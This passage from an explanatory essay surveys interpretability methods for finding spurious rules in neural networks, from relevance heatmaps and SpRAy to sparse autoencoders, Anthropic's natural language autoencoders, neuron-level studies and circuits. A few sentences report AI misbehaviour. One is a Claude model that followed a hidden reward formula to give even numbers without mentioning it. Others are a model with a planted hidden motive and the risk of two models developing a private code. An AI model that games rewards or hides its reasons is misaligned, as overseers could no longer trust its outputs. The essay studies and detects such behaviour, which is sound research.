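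The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of these untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and their heatmaps were bright on the hurdles. The same classifier recognised boats mostly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined networks that had learned to play Atari games from the screen. One played Pinball better than people do without ever using the flippers, which stayed dark in its heatmaps throughout the game. It steered the ball by nudging the table, never hard enough to end the game. It first sent the ball through one switch four times to win an extra ball, then moved it to another switch that it could trigger forever. If the makers wanted ordinary pinball, this is a wrong rule but, like pausing Tetris, not a shortcut.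 The researchers argue that the heatmaps made the trick much easier to see than watching the game would have. They may be right, but a log of the network's button presses would also have shown that it never used the flippers.

Their experiment with Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, makes a better case for heatmaps. They trained six networks, saved each one at 200 stages of training, and measured how much relevance fell on each object. To compare large and small objects, they divided an object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. Relevance rose first on the ball and soon after on the paddle. After about 40 to 50 stages, it began to gather at the edges of the wall, where the networks were learning to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the bricks. Heatmaps of plain gradients missed the tunnel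 completely. They were brightest beside the ball, where moving the ball would have changed the network's expected score the most.

### From one heatmap to a search for rules

A person can study perhaps a few hundred heatmaps before losing patience, and a rule that applies to one picture in fifty is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and groups similar ones automatically. If a classifier recognises most horses by their bodies and some by a tag in the corner of the picture, the heatmaps that highlight the tag form their own group, even though the classifier labels all of the pictures "horse".

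Spectral clustering groups the heatmaps by linking each one to those most like it and looking for sets with few links between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links indicate the number of groups. For example, if four heatmaps are linked only as two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Real groups overlap a little, so the researchers look for a few small eigenvalues followed by a large gap.

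SpRAy automatically sorted the older classifier's horse pictures into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two they highlighted the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. A person still had to look at each group to see what its pictures had in common.

SpRAy then revealed a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures the border was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat the smooth padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. This is one of the better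 pieces of evidence that inspection can find an error nobody suspected, although later trials with hidden artefacts tested that claim more rigorously.

### Artefacts in ImageNet and skin photographs

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues extended the search to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Reading the eigenvalues for every class by hand was impractical, so they scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into groups and examined the highest-scoring classes first.

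They found the same watermark on many pictures of garbage trucks, and Chinese characters across the middle of cardboard cartons. Many of the laptop pictures were computer drawings of one lid seen from the same angle. In the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), one group of heatmaps was bright on the heads of shop mannequins.

To check the ranking, the researchers judged for themselves which classes had artefacts among the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. The score was a good guide among the top 20 but little better than chance among the others, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but artefacts can't be ruled out in the rest. A person also has to judge what the groups show. For swimming trunks, the two groups that stood out most were good pictures of swimming trunks, and only the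 third showed a dubious rule, which relied on men's bare chests.

An experiment with planted artefacts shows how searching heatmaps for them can fail. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit for each network. For six of the networks, the heatmaps split clearly into those for coloured digits and those for plain ones. The network trained with coloured eights often mistook other digits in that colour for eights, but its heatmaps did not reveal this reliance on colour.

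They also found that natural artefacts can be harder to detect than deliberate sabotage. In one training set, they put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures. In another, they put it on a tenth of all the pictures and relabelled those "aeroplane". A method that looks for outliers in a network's activations found the relabelled pictures perfectly, but did barely better than guessing on the real aeroplanes. A patched cat labelled "aeroplane" stands out because the picture doesn't match its label, which isn't true of a patched aeroplane. This should make us cautious about detection methods that have been shown to work only on sabotage.

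Anders and colleagues tried two ways of removing a rule once they had found it. One is to paste the artefact onto pictures of other classes and continue training, so that it no longer goes with a particular answer. The other needs no retraining. They find the direction $v$ (of length 1) that separates activations with the artefact from those without it, and replace an activation $x$ by

$$h(x) = (I - vv^{\top})x + vv^{\top}z$$

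where $z$ is the average activation without the artefact. If $v$ is $(1, 0)$, $x$ is $(5, 2)$ and $z$ is $(1, 3)$, the result is $(1, 2)$. The part along $v$ takes its normal value and the rest stays the same.

The results of pasting were mixed. It clearly helped with the Chinese characters and with a jigsaw pattern printed over pictures of puzzles. But adding the garbage-truck watermark to every test picture hardly lowered accuracy even before any correction, although the watermark was a bright spot in the heatmaps. This may be because the watermark supports the answer "garbage truck" only when the picture also contains a truck, like the product term in the cow score.

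The skin photographs came from ISIC 2019, a collection for training classifiers of skin lesions. Researchers already knew that coloured plasters appear in it only next to harmless moles. A network that treats a plaster as a sign that a mole is harmless could miss a cancer. Anders and colleagues trained a network that classified 82 percent of held-out pictures correctly, then pushed its activations in a late layer along the plaster direction. The average probability it gave to the right answer fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability for "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Their correction largely undid this, but that is weak evidence that the correction works, because it removes the same direction they had just added. Heatmaps of real pictures with plasters are more convincing, because they show that relevance moved from the plasters to the moles after the correction.

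The same correction worked less well on photographs of faces, where a network had learned to treat shirt collars as a sign that the person was a man. The direction the researchers found for collars seems to have also included uncovered ears, and removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy.

### The same fault in models trained without labels

Many image classifiers are now built on a general model that has learned, without class labels, to turn pictures into lists of numbers, with similar lists for related pictures. Developers train small classifiers on those numbers. If the general model relies on the wrong features, every classifier built on it may rely on them too.

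Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for this with a form of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. The method divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture. They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, and found that the model treated two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text printed on them.

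A classifier built on this model to detect COVID-19 had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent. All of its false alarms were on X-rays from a mixed online collection, which was also the source of the COVID-19 cases. It labeled 10 of the 25 COVID-free test X-rays from that collection positive, but correctly classified all 45 from a large archive that predates the pandemic. Splitting the results by source would have revealed the problem without a heatmap, but only to someone who knew where each X-ray came from and thought to check.

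General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, treated pictures of two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Switching off the internal features that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0 percent. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, ignored the logo, but in pictures of people holding fish, they responded mostly to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

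Kauffmann and colleagues think the training methods caused this more than the data did. Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture as belonging together, and a person in the middle is enough to match them. If this explanation is right, collecting more pictures would not necessarily help.

### What a heatmap leaves out

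A heatmap divides the model's score among the parts of a picture, so it has trouble showing that a missing feature mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and classified many sheep without it as cows. In one of these misclassified pictures, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method for image networks, highlighted the sheep, as there was no square to highlight. Integrated gradients would give the corner a score if the baseline were the same picture with the square added, but a person would have no reason to choose that baseline unless they already suspected the square.

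Bacha and George looked at the training pictures instead. Their method first compares how one training picture and one test picture would each change the network's weights $\theta$ if it trained on them:

$$S = \cos\big( \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}} \big)$$

$L$ is the loss on each picture. A small training step on the training picture would reduce the error on the test picture if $S$ is positive and increase it if $S$ is negative. The method computes the gradient of $S$ with respect to each pixel of the training picture, which gives a heatmap of the parts that mattered for this test picture. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap was bright on the square.

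Bacha and George also tested the method on 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures. For each pair, they kept only the 20 percent of the training picture's pixels that the method ranked highest, blanked out the rest, and trained for one more step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 percent instead. So the heatmaps pick out pixels that matter for learning. The red square is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown faults, since the researchers put it there and knew what to look for.

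Even when the feature is in the picture, a heatmap shows where it is but not what it is. If a heatmap highlights grass, the network could be using the colour green, the texture of the blades or the flatness of the ground, and these rules would fail on different photographs. Researchers often add up the scores for red, green and blue to get one brightness per pixel, so the heatmap no longer shows which colour mattered. Anders and colleagues kept the three scores separate in their experiment with coloured digits for this reason.

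Features spread over the whole picture are harder still to spot in a heatmap. If a network used only the average brightness of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, each pixel would account for about 0.002 percent of the effect. The heatmap would be uniform and easy to dismiss as noise.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a real case of this in a system that inspects factory products. The system compares each new picture with pictures of faultless products and raises an alarm if the difference is large. It did well on five kinds of product, with an average score of 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no missed defects. The heatmaps were brightest on the defects, which looked like a sound rule, but they also showed some faint relevance in the background. The researchers then divided the relevance by fineness of detail as well as by position, and found that the background relevance came mostly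 from pixel-level detail unrelated to the defects. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the system missed 26 percent of defects, up from 4 percent.

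## Finding features inside the network

A heatmap can only highlight parts of the input, and some features don't correspond to any particular part. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies on their gender. The clues that someone is a woman vary between biographies and can include the word "she", a first name, or a mention of a husband or a women's college. Deleting one clue leaves the others, and an attribution method spreads small scores over all of them. The reader sees a few faintly highlighted words and has to work out what they have in common.

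The network may already have combined these clues into one signal in its later layers, which rises for any biography of a woman, whatever words it uses. Most methods for finding such signals treat a layer's activations as a point in space, with one axis for each activation, and assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. In a layer with two activations, "female" might be the direction (0.6, 0.8), so moving from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1.8) would make the activations look more like those for a woman's biography. Anders and colleagues used such a direction to correct their skin classifier. They already knew that coloured plasters were the problem, but other methods require less prior knowledge.

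### Testing a concept that someone has named

Concept activation vectors require the most guessing, because the researcher has to name the concept first. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether an image network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The researcher then records the activations $h$ that both groups produce at one layer and trains a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. The concept's vector $v$ is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the activations from the striped pictures.

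A probe alone would show only that stripes are readable. The method therefore also measures how the "zebra" score $f$ responds to a small step along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla_h f(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla_h f$ lists the slope of the score for each activation. If the slopes for one picture are 2 and 1, and $v$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $S$ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. With slopes of 1 and −2, $S$ would be −1. The result is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. Any two sets of pictures give some direction, even if the sets have nothing to do with stripes, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and discarded concepts whose results did not differ reliably from chance.

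They also used the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and often graded mild cases as moderate. Its score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of damage that is more typical of moderate disease, and a specialist who saw this result wanted the network to rely less on that damage. The specialist could recognise the wrong rule from the explanation, but someone first had to think of that type of damage and collect pictures of it. The vector can also pick up whatever tends to accompany the concept in the example pictures, as happened to Anders and colleagues with collars and uncovered ears.

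### Asking questions about an activation

A researcher can question an activation oracle without first collecting examples. The oracle is a language model that receives another model's activation in place of a word, along with a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answers in ordinary sentences. Karvonen and colleagues named these tools. Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they instruct a model to steer a conversation towards paradoxes in quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to report that topic when asked.

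This limits the training data to things researchers can arrange and check, so a developer who asks about an unknown fault has to hope that the oracle's skill carries over. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When the researchers asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

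If a researcher asks whether the model treats the user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. An unprompted mention of Russian would be better evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher with no question in mind could start by looking at what activates each neuron in the network. The standard view is that this fails because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, writing that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

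The usual explanation is *superposition*: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first neuron then helps represent all three features, and someone who looked only at that neuron would find it confusing. But a later layer can tell the features apart. If only the second is present, multiplying the activations by each direction in turn gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 0, 1 and 0. If the first two features are both present, each comes out at only 0.5, so the scheme works best when few features are present at a time. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas in its title. Polysemanticity is what researchers observe in neurons, and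 superposition is one possible cause.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations $h$ of the model they want to study. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature in the dictionary. A common loss is

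$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each set of activations with only a few features. In the example with two neurons, the ideal autoencoder has $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as the rows of $W_e$ and the columns of $W_d$, and all its constants are zero. It turns the activations (−0.5, 0.87) into $f = (0, 1, 0)$ and rebuilds them exactly. Real dictionaries contain thousands or millions of features.

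Nobody has to name the concepts before training, but a person or another language model has to label each feature afterwards, usually from the text that activates it most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this labelling can be difficult.

### Removing gender from a classifier of biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to repair a classifier. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. In its training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so sorting the biographies by gender gave the same answer as sorting them by profession.

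The researchers first found the 67 autoencoder features that most influenced the classifier's answers. They then looked at the text that activated each feature and the feature's effect on the model's output, and judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on balanced data, with equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female professors and male professors.

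| Classifier | Profession right (percent) | Right in the worst of the four groups (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed data | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| The same, with neurons removed | 75.5 | 41.5 |
| The same, with the 55 features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained on the skewed data | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

Before the repair, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time, so it was detecting gender more than profession. After the researchers removed the features and retrained it, the classifier did about as well overall as one trained on balanced data, although they had used no balanced data to choose the features. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though they chose the neurons using the balanced biographies.

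Anyone who suspected that the network used gender could have found this rule without looking inside, by swapping the names and pronouns and watching the answers change. Marks and colleagues also knew what was wrong with their data. But they judged each feature by whether it had to do with profession, so they would also have removed an irrelevant feature they had not expected. The repair is a stronger result than finding the rule, because it needed no examples that broke the usual pairing of gender and profession.

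Later work extended the experiment in two ways. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included an automated version, with a language model as the judge, in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. They found that autoencoders with better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, were not reliably better at practical tasks. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removed unwanted directions during training so that the model could not learn to rely on them. In models that become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, this cut malicious answers about tenfold.

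A sparse autoencoder may also have no feature for a concept that is rare in its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a planted hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. Their autoencoder, trained on generic text, had a feature for one of the habits, chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive. Anthropic's interpretability team did much of the early work on sparse autoencoders. The team used to aim to break whole networks down into understandable parts, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

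### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method called the natural language autoencoder. It also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. The method needs neither a question nor a dictionary. If a second model can rebuild the activation from the passage alone, the passage must contain much of the information in the activation.

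The method uses three copies of one language model. Researchers leave the first copy, the target, unchanged. They collect its activations $h$ from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale each activation to length 1.

The second copy is the *verbalizer*. Its prompt is a request to describe an activation, with a marker where a word would normally go. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before its first layer. At the marker, the researchers replace this list with the activation multiplied by a fixed constant. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). It receives the activation but not the text that the target was processing.

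The third copy is the *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map turns its activations at the last token into a reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both models to minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

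Here $AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ is the reconstructor, and $z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)$ means that the verbalizer samples an explanation for $h$. To make the error easier to interpret, they report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always answering with the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

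Starting both models as plain copies of the target works badly, because the verbalizer has never processed a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both models a *warm start*. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each cut-off text and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

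It also means that the explanations start out as one model's guesses about what another is computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The style of the lists, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of training.

The main training then updates both models on each batch. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output consists of separate words, which cannot be shifted slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward:

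$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

For the open models in the study, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. A penalty for drifting too far keeps the text readable. The fraction explained grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, training raised this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

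This reward does not require the explanations to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction improved. To check the finished autoencoders for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The fraction explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

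The explanations mentioned user traits that a model could infer from a conversation, such as gender and occupation, without anyone asking about them. Features of this kind mattered in the biographies. The explanations also helped Anthropic trace several faults in Claude. But they contain false statements at a substantial rate, sometimes about the text the target has just read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading them for recurring themes and checking the findings by other methods.

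Like a probe, a natural language autoencoder reports what an activation contains, which need not be what the model uses. But researchers can test for use by editing the explanation. They change some words, run both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference $\Delta$ to the target's activation at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

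In one test the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than with a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the model used what the explanation described. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model.

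The score of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Variance measures how much activations differ, not how much those differences affect the output, so a description could still omit a feature that decides the answer. Each activation takes hundreds of words to describe, so reading the descriptions for every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

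The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method from 2026, takes much less computation. It estimates how a small change at a middle layer usually changes the final layer, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to translate an activation into the words it would tend to promote. In October Anthropic described an improved version that first sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give noisy readings. The output is a ranked list of words, so the lens works poorly for anything that no single word expresses.

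### Whether neurons are the right unit

Dictionaries and verbalizers both require researchers to train a second model to study the first, and the second can introduce its own errors. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that single neurons are mostly readable, which would make the second model unnecessary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the opposite view while at OpenAI.

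Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense to the researchers who first studied it. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, a smaller network should pack unrelated things into the same neuron. Instead, its neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

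Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many neurons seem to mix several jobs because their original job expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes, and Cammarata says they should not be taken as precise.

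In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view by looking at what neurons do instead of what activates them. In a language model, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

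This is a narrower claim than saying that neurons respond to only one thing. The John neuron still responds to both hacking tools and scripture. Someone who knows only that the neuron is active can't tell which one it is responding to, so the standard view and this result can both be true of it.

Some researchers doubt the broader claim. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Its neurons were harder to understand than directions computed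 from many neurons together, and they explained the network less completely. This result need not contradict Cammarata, who attributes such problems to older network designs.

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in these groups at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that responds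 to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

The first of these results looks less impressive in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-mixture models. A person could not inspect 286,000 neurons for a single token, even if each had one clear function.

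Both sides may be right about different parts of the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to pack features tightly in the residual stream, where the need for space is greatest, but not in the neurons. Packing them everywhere would create too much interference. Sparse autoencoders and verbalizers often read the residual stream, so on this view they would still be useful even if each neuron represented a single feature.

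Readable neurons would have practical advantages for finding wrong rules. They come with the model, so a rare concept can't be missing merely because a dictionary never learned it. Researchers can also compare each neuron before and after further training to see what changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received such training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

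The biographies experiment is a reason for caution about using neurons, since removing them repaired much less of the damage than removing dictionary features. Pythia-70M is tiny, and if small networks have neurons for broad categories, as Cammarata found in image models, removing one may destroy useful information along with the information about gender. Repeating the experiment on a modern model would be a fairer test.

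The results about neurons are also mostly averages, or concern each neuron's main function, so they may miss a wrong rule that affects few inputs. If a rule applies to one text in a thousand, switching off the weak activations behind it would hardly change the average loss. The rule could also look like a minor secondary response in a neuron whose main function is legitimate, as the response to tornadoes does in the neuron for Colorado.

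## Tracing the algorithm a network has learned

A list of the features a network uses leaves out how the network combines them. Suppose two cow classifiers both use shape and grass. The first labels a photograph "cow" if it shows either a cow's shape or grass, and the second only if it shows both. Their feature lists are identical, but the first labels an empty meadow "cow" and the second misses every cow on a beach. To tell them apart, a developer needs the algorithm, meaning the steps that lead from the features to the answer.

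Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for the algorithms a network has learned. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe its aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Most work so far aims only to find a *circuit*, the set of internal features and connections that together carry out one computation.

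### A bracket checker that accepts ")("

Take a network that checks whether brackets match. It should accept "(())" and "()()" and reject "(()". A correct checker goes from left to right, adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. It accepts the string if the total ends at 0 and never falls below 0 on the way. Now suppose someone traces the network's computation and finds only this:

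$$\text{accept if } \sum_i w_i = 0$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the bracket at position $i$ opens and −1 if it closes. Rearranging the brackets doesn't change the sum. The network accepts "()", so it must also wrongly accept ")(". We can predict this error from the formula without testing the input.

An ordinary test could easily miss the fault. If its makers produced the wrong examples by deleting one bracket from correct strings, every wrong example has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the counting rule scores 100 percent. The rule also accepts all 184,756 strings with ten brackets of each kind, though only 16,796 of them match correctly. None of the other 167,960 could appear in that test. A list of the features the network uses wouldn't reveal the fault either, since a correct checker also uses both kinds of bracket.

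The developer then gives the network ")(" to see whether it accepts the string. Testing a prediction like this is the strongest way to expose a wrong rule. If the network accepts the string, an unaltered network has made a plain error on an ordinary input, which even people who distrust the inspection method can check. If it rejects the string, the developer learns at once that they misread the algorithm.

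But one successful prediction doesn't confirm the whole reading. A network that accepted every string of even length would also accept ")(". The string "((" distinguishes the two rules, because the even-length rule accepts it and the counting rule rejects it. So it helps to test several strings for which rival readings predict different outputs.

The best-known real case concerns the caption-matching model CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to writing about it. One responded to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. This suggested that adding writing to a picture could make CLIP misclassify it, and it did. CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog with dollar signs printed over it as a piggy bank. A tester might have guessed that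 a model trained on captions would rely too heavily on text, but examining the neurons let researchers predict which symbols would cause which mistake.

### An unfamiliar way to add

Researchers have traced learned algorithms most completely in small networks trained on a single task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. The networks had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On a clock face, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

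For $p$ numbers, let $\omega = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. The network represents $a$ by $\cos \omega a$ and $\sin \omega a$, does the same for $b$, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry such as

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos \omega(a + b - c)$, which is highest when $c$ is right. A single value of $k$ separates neighbouring answers poorly. With $p = 100$ and $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. Adding the scores for $k = 37$ changes these scores to 2 and 0.31. The trained networks used between three and eight such frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

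Nanda and colleagues checked this interpretation against the weights and activations, and tested it by removing frequencies. The angle method is a strange rule but a correct one. Finding it also explained grokking, in which a network first memorises its training sums and much later, and apparently suddenly, starts to get new ones right. The angle method had in fact developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, which the network lost afterwards.

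The algorithm found in one network isn't necessarily the one another network uses for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that when later researchers changed the training settings, the networks learned qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

### Activation patching and a bag of heuristics

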